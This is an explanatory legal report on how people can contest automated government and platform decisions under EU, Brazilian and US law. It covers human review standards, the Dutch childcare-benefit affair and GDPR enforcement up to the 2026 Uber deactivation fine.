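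The person must also have a protected interest in life, liberty or property. Property here includes a benefit or a public job if the law gives the person a legitimate claim to it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university teacher whose one-year contract had run out was not entitled to a hearing, because he had no legitimate claim to another contract, only a hope of one. The Houston teachers did have a protected interest in keeping their jobs, as do people already receiving welfare. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have one, although several federal appeals courts have held that they do where a statute requires officials to pay everyone who qualifies. Two people with the same error in their files may therefore have different rights if one already receives the benefit and the other has just applied.

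In the United States, a claimant who lost a benefit has the same right to a hearing whether an algorithm, a clerk or both cut it off, so nobody has to prove whether the decision was automated. The main advantage of the American approach is that it avoids that question, which the Amsterdam courts spent two years on.

### When a program is a rule

A claimant can also challenge a government program without contesting any single decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before making a binding rule. States have similar statutes. If software determines what staff must do in every case, a claimant can argue that the software is a rule, or contains one, and that the agency adopted it unlawfully.

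Legal challenges to scoring formulas predate modern software. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), prisoners challenged guidelines that assigned points for factors such as previous convictions, then combined the total with the seriousness of the offence to suggest how many months a prisoner should serve. The board regarded the guidelines as general policy, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that they required public notice and comment because they limited decision-makers' discretion.

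Nurses in Arkansas used to judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state began using a program that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours, and many lost care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's highest court upheld a temporary order against the system because the agency had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. A trial judge struck down the rule that introduced the system the next year.

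Agencies can answer the argument that a program is a rule requiring notice and comment by saying that it only applies rules they have already published, or that staff remain free to depart from its result. Both are questions of fact, and the best evidence on the second is how often staff override the program. An agency whose staff accepted the output in 9,990 of 10,000 cases will struggle to show that it is only advice. Federal law also exempts rules about benefits, grants, loans and contracts from notice and comment. The federal health department voluntarily followed the procedure for such rules from 1971 until it ended that policy in 2025, so the argument is now weaker for federal benefits, where automated decisions affect many poor people. It remains stronger in states whose statutes have no such exemption.

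A successful claim sets the program aside for everyone, which no individual appeal can do. But the agency may then consult the public and adopt much the same program, and no judge will have ruled on how many hours of care any one person should receive. Spain's Supreme Court rejected a related argument in the BOSCO case.

### Four hard cases

| Decision | EU: Article 22 | Brazil: Article 20 | US: due process |
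|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk sees a risk flag and signs the refusal of a benefit | Applies if the signature is a formality | Applies if the signature is a formality | Applies if the person had a protected interest, whoever decided |
| A ranking puts a job applicant too low for a recruiter to notice | Probably applies | Probably applies | Does not apply to a private employer, and seldom to a public one |
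| A fraud score only triggers an investigation | Usually does not apply | Arguably applies | Does not apply until government takes something away |
| A platform bans a user | Applies if software decided alone and the loss is serious | Applies if software decided alone | Does not apply |

Much depends on the word "solely" when a clerk signs the decision. In Europe and Brazil, the agency will point to the signature, and the claimant has to find out what the clerk saw and how often clerks disagreed with the flag. *SCHUFA* may help because it directs attention to the flag and how strongly the clerk relied on it. But that case involved two companies and a gap in legal protection between them. An agency that runs its own software can argue that no such gap exists, since it made the final decision and can explain it.

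When software ranks job applicants, it is hard to identify a decision to contest. Suppose a recruiter receives 2,000 applications, reads the first 50 and hires one of those people. The employer will say that a human chose, which is true for the 50, but no human considered the applicant ranked 1,400th. Software alone rejected that applicant, which closely fits the example of online recruitment in recital 71 of the GDPR. The employer can then argue that the volume made automation necessary, but Article 22(3) still entitles the applicant to contest the result. An American applicant has no general right to have the decision reviewed, and would have to bring a claim under a particular statute, usually one on discrimination.

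A fraud score that leads only to an investigation is usually outside Article 22, because an investigator decides what happens next. That changes if the agency stops payments during the investigation, or if investigators confirm nearly every flag, which would make the score close to the one in *SCHUFA*. Brazil's wording is broader, since a score that labels someone a likely fraudster arguably defines a profile. American law offers little protection at this stage. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter after an arrest that never led to a conviction. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process protections.

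The legal systems differ most on platform bans. A driver who loses a livelihood easily meets Article 22's third condition, while someone banned from a game might not. In Brazil, a panel of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça ruled in 2024 that a driver removed from a ride-hailing app could seek review under Article 20, although the company may suspend the account before hearing the driver if the conduct is serious. An American driver can rely only on the contract the company wrote and any local law on the subject.

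Newer EU laws let people contest bans without proving that software acted alone. The Digital Services Act lets users of larger online platforms complain about a suspension for breaking the platform's rules, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further. It requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account, and gives workers the right to have decisions reviewed if an automated system made or supported them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The four Uber drivers would have had a simpler case under these rules, because a decision can still be reviewed when two employees approve whatever the software proposes.

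### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While these laws extended protection, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 itself. It published the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make such decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also wanted an automated decision to be able to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. *Beyond Simplification*, written for EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and could make automation the default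 in employment and credit.

The first change alters less than that description implies, because a decision that a controller may take "only where" an exception applies is still unlawful when none does. The second would matter a good deal. CK, the customer refused a €10 phone contract in Vienna, could now argue that the company did not need to automate the decision because a clerk could have considered her application. The Commission's wording would remove that argument, though she could still contest the result under paragraph 3, which the Commission left unchanged. More decisions would therefore be lawful, and the main protection would be a later review, which people get only if they ask for it.

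The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, at first resisted the amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a February compromise text that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. On 21 May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a version that brought the amendment back in a different form. It restored the "right not to be subject", put the three exceptions in the same paragraph, and moved the sentence about contracts from the article to recital 38. Under that recital, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should also use the least intrusive one.

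Barczentewicz (2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*) supports the reform but regrets the move, calling the sentence the Commission's most useful clarification. On this account, the restored wording keeps the prohibition in principle that the Court endorsed in *SCHUFA*. Recitals are not binding, but the Court used recital 71 to decide what counts as a decision, and it could use recital 38 to decide what counts as necessary. Regulators who now read the contract exception strictly would have to explain why the recital does not change their view.

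The same May text would also make access requests easier to refuse. A controller could refuse one if it showed that the person intended to abuse the right, and the Council's examples include using it to adversely affect court proceedings. Companies could try this argument against groups such as the foundation that used drivers' access requests to estimate how much drivers had lost under Uber's pay system. Someone refused access might never learn enough to contest an automated decision.

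In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (netzpolitik.org, 2026). The May wording is only a guide to that position, because the Council changed other parts of the package over the summer. For example, it had moved a provision on training AI with personal data into a recital by May, but in October, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the provision was back among the articles.

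Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in the form the EU adopted in 2016. British law, by contrast, has generally permitted solely automated decisions with safeguards since February 2026, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

### What is left of Colorado's law

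Colorado tried to create similar rights against private companies. Its 2024 act covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care. A company using such a system would have had to tell people about it, give reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. It would also have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

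Colorado's legislature had already postponed its AI act to June 2026 when the AI company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. In May, legislators replaced it with a narrower act that drops the duty of care against discrimination and the requirement to carry out impact assessments. The new act keeps notice, a plain-language account of the system's role after an adverse decision, and the chance to correct data. It also keeps human review, but only to the extent commercially reasonable. The state attorney general enforces the act, and people cannot sue under it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody in Colorado has yet been able to use either version.

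The replacement is still broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies when software materially influences a decision. A company therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision. The applicant in 1,400th place would probably be entitled to notice and could ask for a human to review the application. The employer could reply that rereading 1,950 applications is not commercially reasonable.

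## What counts as a genuine review

An employer could claim to offer human review by paying someone to click through 1,950 rejected applications in an afternoon. A second decision is likely to correct errors only if the reviewer:

1. has the authority to change the outcome;
2. sees the relevant data, including whatever the person affected wants to add;
3. understands what the software did and where it tends to go wrong; and
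4. has enough time for the case.

A genuine review requires the power to change the decision, access to the full file, and an understanding of how the software works, and a reviewer may lack any one of these. A call-centre agent may see that a bank's file is out of date but be unable to reverse the refusal. A manager may be able to reverse it but see only a score. A benefits official with the power and the full file may not know that the software spreads a year's pay evenly over twelve months, and may mistake a seasonal worker's honest reports for fraud.

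Time is the easiest requirement for an outsider to check, because they need to know only the number of cases and the hours worked. An employee who must clear 100 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna, who were qualified and had the power to approve claims, had rejected more than 300,000 in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

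### The European test

European regulators call the standard meaningful human involvement. They apply it before any challenge, to decide whether a decision was solely automated, and again when someone challenges the decision. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply a program's results without influencing them. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

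Human review can also come after a challenge, when Article 22(3) entitles the person to human intervention. The reviewer should then also assess any additional information the person supplies, according to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary of the regulators' draft guidelines by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. A company that shows real human involvement in the original decision, as Uber did in the fourth driver's case, does not have to provide this second review.

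The EU-wide test covers authority and data, and "competence" presumably includes some understanding of the software, but the test does not mention time. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since gone into more detail. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the EU guidelines, academic work, a few court decisions and the experience of its own staff. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance of July 2025 expects human assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. This is a demanding standard. A credit officer who sees only that an applicant scored 55 points when 60 were required has no basis for disagreeing with the software. The guidance does not bind judges, but companies have reason to read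 it because the same authority fined Uber in August 2026.

Article 14 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much and disregard their output. For the uses listed in Annex III, this applies from December 2027. The requirement may make reviewers better equipped, but it does not give anyone a right to a review.

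### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

The original text of the LGPD, from August 2018, let people request review "by a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Machado Meyer's *Tabela comparativa*, a law firm's comparison of the successive versions, shows that a provisional measure deleted those words in December 2018 but kept the right to request review. A provisional measure takes effect at once, but Congress must later approve it. *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 2018*, a briefing by legislative consultants (Nazareno and Pinheiro, 2019), reports that members proposed 176 amendments to the measure, including one to restore the human reviewer.

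In 2019 Congress agreed on a compromise that would have required a human to carry out the review, under ANPD rules that took into account the organisation's nature and size or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision on 8 July. The Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* argues that requiring human review of every solely automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. It adds that the requirement would interfere with credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit, affecting inflation and monetary policy.

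The message overstated the burden. The ANPD could have set lighter duties for small companies, and a human would have had to review a decision only when someone asked. The cost would have depended on how many people asked and how long each review took, and the message gave no estimate of either.

On 2 October 2019, Congress failed to override the veto, which would have required the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators. The state technology company Serpro concluded in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that another machine could now carry out the review. Nobody used the right in its 2018 form, because the LGPD took effect only in 2020.

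A machine can meet some of the four requirements. It has plenty of time, and a company can give it the power to reverse a refusal. If the applicant has corrected an old address, running the score again may be enough. But the same model with the same data will normally return the same answer, and a model cannot use information that its inputs don't cover, such as a letter from a hospital explaining three missed payments. A different model might catch some errors, unless it was trained on the same flawed records.

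Maranhão and a co-author see Brazilian law as a deliberate design, not merely a weaker version of the European rule, because it combines the right to review with criteria for building protection into the systems themselves. Those criteria may prevent errors, but they do not provide a reviewer for the errors that remain.

Some Brazilian judges have in effect restored human review. *Relatório do Painel nos Tribunais* (2026), a survey of rulings on the LGPD, finds that courts dealing with blocked accounts often rely on Article 20 to require reasons and a chance of human review. Some have held that an automated block without any defence or human review is unlawful, and have ordered the platform to reactivate the account and pay damages. In August 2025 a regional labour court in Ceará found that a ride-hailing company had violated Article 20's guarantees by removing a driver without a hearing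 or adequate reasons. Other judges dismiss such claims because the driver cannot prove that he formally asked the platform for review before suing. In credit-score cases, many judges cite Article 20 but decide based on other rights, such as access or correction.

Uber's Brazilian terms, quoted in *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo* (Velloso and Souza, 2025), let drivers request a review "in certain cases". The driver may not work while the request is pending, and Uber's decision is final. Its competitor 99 can, under its terms, end a driver's access without notice and permanently delete the driver's information, which could leave a later reviewer with nothing to examine. Velloso and Souza argue that a platform should not be able to rely on such clauses unless it has given the driver a chance to respond, because constitutional rights to a defence also apply between private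 parties. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça's 2024 ruling, however, lets companies suspend some drivers before they have had a chance to respond.

### Hearings before and after a benefit stops

American due process law is more specific than Article 22 about who the reviewer must be and when the review must happen. Before *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before stopping their payments and let them send a written statement to a more senior official, but they got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because an eligible recipient who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting.

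The recipient may speak in person, present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must give reasons that rest on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The justices thought a written statement was not enough because many recipients could not write effectively. These rules largely meet the four requirements. They work less well when the evidence is a score, because the recipient cannot question a witness about it unless the agency sends someone who understands the software.

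The agency has to keep paying until the hearing. New York objected that it would never recover the money from people who lost, and the Court accepted that cost. Payment pending appeal also gives the agency a reason to hurry, because without it the hardship of a long queue falls mostly on the claimant.

Several programmes now have rules of this kind. Under Medicaid, an agency must generally continue a service if the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect. That may be only ten days after the notice, so someone who needs two weeks to find a lawyer can lose the protection. The agency may also try to recover the cost of the continued service from a person who loses the hearing, and this may deter people with good cases.

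### A Mathews balance for an automated cut

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court refused to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968, and in 1972 officials decided that he had recovered. He could object in writing and have a hearing later, with back pay if he won. The majority thought this was enough because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and the decisions rested mainly on doctors' reports, which it considered more reliable than the disputed facts in welfare cases. Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and, after creditors took their furniture, had to sleep in one bed.

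The two sides even disagreed about how often officials were wrong. Reversals made up 58.6% of appealed decisions but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court gave neither figure much weight.

To see how the three *Mathews* factors apply, suppose a state pays poor households $300 a month in cash, and software compares its records with employers' wage reports. Each year the software flags 10,000 households as earning too much, and the agency stops their payments. A household that appeals waits four months for a decision. *Goldberg* would already entitle households to a hearing before the cut if they request one. The harder question is whether the agency must also protect households that never request a hearing, by having an employee contact every flagged household and check its payslips before sending the notice.

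Suppose this check costs $60 per household, delays each cut by ten days and catches three-quarters of the errors. Its value then depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

| | 20% of flags are wrong | 2% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cuts without the check | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong cuts the check prevents | 1,500 | 150 |
| Four months' benefits for those households | $1,800,000 | $180,000 |
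| Staff costs | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Ten days' extra payments to ineligible households | $800,000 | $980,000 |

The private interest, the first *Mathews* factor, is the same in both columns because a household in either one may be unable to buy food. The second factor, the risk of error and the value of the safeguard, is ten times as large in the left column. The third, the government's interest, is about $1.4 million in the left column and slightly more in the right. In purely financial terms, the check is worth its cost if at least 16% of the flags are wrong.

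A judge should require it well below that point. The calculation treats a dollar withheld from a poor family as no worse than a dollar the state overpays. It also assumes that every wrongly cut household appeals and recovers the money after four months, but those that never appeal lose far more. Often nobody has measured the error rate, and a judge could reasonably count that uncertainty against the agency, which could have checked a sample of flags.

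### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

A judge who reviews a federal agency's action under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard looks mainly at the agency's reasoning. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. The judge may not simply substitute a different policy.

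An agency would probably lose in court if it cut someone's benefit because of a wage match and ignored proof in the file that the wages belonged to another person with the same name. The agency would then usually make a new decision, and it could reach the same outcome for better reasons. A judge has the time and independence that a caseworker may lack, but has limited power over the outcome and little evidence beyond the agency's record.

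Judges also tolerate some secrecy in the evidence supporting an agency's decision. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified about the jobs that a disability claimant could still do but refused to hand over the private survey data behind the testimony. The Supreme Court held that this refusal did not automatically make the testimony too weak to support a decision against the claimant. An agency could similarly argue that a vendor's score can support a decision even if the vendor keeps the underlying data private.

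### Do reviewers change what the software produces?

Records from Poland suggest that letting staff override a result may change very little. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to official data obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the software was objective. Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the low rate, because a three-way sorting based on a short computer-based interview is unlikely to have been right 99 times in 100. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

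Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies may also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the employee who is supposed to correct it. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

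Newer experiments mostly support this. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany an AI system's recommendations on whom to hire or lend to. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

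In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases.

People may defer to a confident recommendation whatever its source. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from a human expert and found no greater deference to the algorithm. If people do defer to confident recommendations in general, adding a second official who sees the first official's conclusion will not help much either.

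### New evidence from the person affected

These studies are about people who see little more than a recommendation, before anyone has complained. A reviewer who hears a challenge can also get information from the person affected that the software did not have. For example, a payslip showing that the wages belong to someone else with the same name gives the reviewer a reason to disagree with the software, and understanding it takes no technical skill.

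Evidence from real decisions supports this argument. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with the call itself and other records.

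Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they appeared to make more use of relevant information that it lacked. So extra information helps some reviewers, but most of these judges either did not have it or used it badly.

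In the *Mathews* disability appeals, claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, and 30–40% of appealed cases led to a fresh medical examination. That may explain part of the 58.6% reversal rate, although people who appealed probably also had stronger cases than those who did not. These figures don't show how many decisions a reviewer would have reversed from the original file alone.

A rule that requires reviewers to ask for new evidence therefore seems more useful than one that only requires a human to be present. It still depends on the affected person knowing what evidence to send, which they can't learn from a refusal that gives only a score.

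### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents had a right to challenge the tax office's decisions, and many used it, but for years it did not help most of them. The state pays a childcare allowance in advance and calculates the final amount later. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to pick applications for closer checks, and lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials then examined the selected files by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why the model had given a file a high score.

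The most damaging rule, which was not part of the software, let the tax office reclaim the whole year's allowance if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all of it. In some fraud investigations, officials also stopped the allowance before they had established any fraud, so families lost the money, and sometimes the childcare that let them work, while they waited for a decision on their objections. *Goldberg* was meant to prevent this kind of hardship.

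Parents appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, which held for years that the law did not let the tax office reclaim less than the full amount. In October 2019 it reversed this position and ruled that officials could and should consider whether the amount was proportionate. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice) criticised judges, ministers, officials and parliament itself, and the government resigned the next month. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

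The judges were human, independent and far better resourced than a clerk with 100 flags to clear. But the appeals were futile because the judges believed they had no authority to change the outcome. New evidence could help a parent who found a missing receipt, but not one who admitted to a €500 gap. Payment pending appeal would have postponed the debt without reducing it. A better explanation of the risk score would have shown parents why officials had looked at their files, but they would still have faced the demand for full repayment.

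A right to contest the score itself might have helped the people whom the model had selected partly because of their nationality, if the law recognised that selection as a decision. This was still unclear years later, in April 2024, when the minister responsible for the tax office asked the data protection authority how Article 22 applies to software that selects tax returns and benefit claims (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024).

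Hearing the appeals one by one also hid the pattern, because a judge with a single file saw a family with incomplete paperwork. The National Ombudsman, who investigated the treatment of 232 families together, concluded in August 2017 that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh. The Council of State took two more years to change its interpretation.

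## How often the European rights are used and enforced

The GDPR's rights against automated decisions have applied in the EU since May 2018, but nobody counts how many people use them. Courts, regulators and researchers keep partial records of related rulings, complaints and fines, and of firms' replies to test requests.

### Rulings on automated decisions

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, reviewed more than 70 documents in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (May 2022). They come from 18 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom and the regulator that supervises the EU's own institutions. Nineteen are court rulings, and the rest are regulators' decisions, opinions and general guidance. The documents deal with job applications, credit scores, welfare payments, tax fraud, platform work, online exams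 and facial recognition in schools.

The number of people who had won under Article 22 by 2022 must be well below 70. The review also includes some rulings older than the GDPR, general guidance that does not decide anyone's case, and cases in which the regulator found that Article 22 did not apply and relied on another rule, such as the duty to inform people. However, the review could include only what courts and regulators had made public, and regulators close many complaints without publishing anything.

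European regulators receive more than 100,000 complaints a year about all kinds of data protection issues. Even if each of the 70 documents had resulted from a complaint, those complaints would make up fewer than one in 5,000 of all those received in the GDPR's first four years.

Several later cases concern credit. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, lists three more. Austria's data protection authority ruled certain automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. Two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against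 a solar company that ran automated credit checks before its site visits. PPC Land concludes that Article 22 is no longer dormant. That seems right, although a few cases a year is very little for a rule that covers online lending, hiring and platform work across the EU.

Regulators have also fined some companies. The table lists six fines that involved Article 22, but it is not complete. Most of these fines also covered other breaches, so nobody can tell how much of each amount was for automated decisions.

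| Year | Authority | Company | Decisions at issue | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Italy | Foodinho, a delivery company owned by Glovo | Rating riders and giving them work | €2.6 million |
| 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo Italy | Rating riders and giving them work | €2.5 million |
| 2023 | Berlin | A bank | Refusing a credit card | €300,000 |
| 2024 | Italy | Foodinho | Managing and blocking riders | €5 million |
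| 2025 | Hamburg | A finance company | Refusing credit cards | €492,000 |
| 2026 | Netherlands | Uber | Deactivating drivers | €824,990,000 |

The Berlin case shows how one customer can get a regulator to act. The bank's software refused a man a credit card although he had a good credit record and a high income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but did not give the reasons for his refusal. The Berlin authority decided that he could not contest the refusal without knowing which facts had counted against him. He had an unusual advantage, because he knew his finances were sound and so had good reason to suspect a mistake.

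### Tests of access requests

Most people have to ask for an explanation before they can challenge an algorithmic decision. Researchers can test how well this works by sending requests themselves and recording the responses.

For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany three times between 2015 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of vendors were unreachable or never replied, and vendors fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests. The share of fulfilled requests fell again between the start of the GDPR and the last round, which the researchers had not expected. Between 7% and 13% of replies contained deceptive or misleading statements.

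Two older studies found similar problems under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. Ausloos and Dewitte (2018), in *Shattering One-Way Mirrors*, sent access requests to about 60 online services in the first half of 2017 and concluded that most did not handle them adequately. They found that staff were often unaware of the right, badly organised or unwilling to help. *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017), by Norris and colleagues, reports on requests sent in ten European countries, which included a question about whether the organisation made automated decisions about the requester. In 71% of cases the organisation ignored this question or did not answer it as the law required.

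These researchers knew the law and sent follow-up letters, so an ordinary person would probably do worse. They also asked for stored data, which is fairly easy to provide. An app company can export a user's account data with one command, but a lender that has bought a score from a credit agency may not know how the agency calculated it. A company that replies well to a request for stored data may therefore be unable to explain why it refused someone.

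Regulators' findings are more favourable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities and coordinates their work, describes a joint examination from 2024 in *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025. Thirty-two authorities examined how controllers handle access requests, and 1,185 controllers answered their questions. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high.

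The difference probably comes from the method. The authorities mainly asked controllers to describe their procedures, and a company with a written procedure can truthfully say so. The researchers examined the replies they received. Their results are a better guide to what a requester can expect, although the largest of the three tests covers only apps and ended in 2019.

### Complaints, investigations and fines

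Someone who gets no proper answer can complain to a regulator. Regulators receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to a July 2024 European Commission report summarised by PPC Land (2026). That figure covers every subject, including unwanted marketing and security cameras. The Commission also counted more than 20,000 investigations that authorities had started on their own initiative since 2018, or roughly 3,300 a year. These investigations can cover automated decisions that nobody has complained about.

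The Commission counted almost 2,400 entries for cross-border cases in the authorities' shared case system. Lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions, and 990 of these led to a final decision that the company had broken the law. A company whose case reaches a draft decision usually loses, partly because authorities can drop or settle weaker complaints earlier.

The authorities fined companies and public bodies about €1.15 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land, which took the figure from the Board's annual report. Almost half of that was Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring data to China and informing users poorly. Because the total depends on when a few very large cases end, it can double or halve from one year to the next without any change in how regulators treat ordinary complaints.

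Regulators also collect much less in fines than they announce. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. A Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine and sent the case back to the regulator.

At the other end of the scale, PPC Land reports that Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and 2,037 investigations in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. That is about one fine for every 1,600 new cases, though the comparison is rough because fines imposed in one year often end cases from earlier years. An authority can also reprimand a company or order it to change its practice without fining it, so the two fines understate what the Portuguese regulator achieved. Still, a company that breaks the rules in Portugal has little reason to expect a fine.

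Portugal does not appear to be laxer than the Netherlands, since fines are clearly rare in both countries. PPC Land cites Board statistics for 2018 to 2023 in which the Dutch authority imposed a fine in only 0.03% of its cases, about half the Portuguese rate for 2025. The two authorities may define a case differently, so the Dutch rate may not actually be the lower one. The amounts of the fines differ so much mainly because Uber and other large companies have their European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority handles the cross-border complaints about them.

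The figure PPC Land gives for the Netherlands in 2025, €353.4 million across 42 enforcement actions, looks like a running total since 2018. In August 2026 the Enforcement Tracker, a private database, listed 43 Dutch fines for all years combined, and the €290 million Uber fine, which would account for most of the total, dates from 2024.

These totals do not separate automated decisions from other subjects, so they do not show how many of the 100,000 yearly complaints concern Article 22.

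### The Uber fine

The largest fine for automated decisions, 825 million euros against Uber, began with about 170 French drivers. One of them, Brahim Ben Ali, led a drivers' movement. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain data from apps and platforms, assisted the drivers. In its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association reports finding that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, with no warning and no chance to appeal.

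The association dates the complaint to 2019. The CNIL, which received it from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, dates it to 2020 and says the Ligue added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its investigation in April 2021, according to *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing on an earlier fine.

The complaint covered three matters, which the Dutch authority decided separately. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for giving drivers too little information about their data. In July 2024 it fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. Its decision on deactivations followed on 17 August 2026, about six years after the complaint. The three fines total almost €1.125 billion, nearly as much as all European authorities together imposed in 2025.

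The last decision concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete them. It also tracked customer ratings. The authority found that the software then acted by itself:

- if it suspected fraud, it blocked the driver temporarily;
- if ratings were too low, it also blocked the driver temporarily; and
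- if ratings stayed too low, it deactivated the account permanently.

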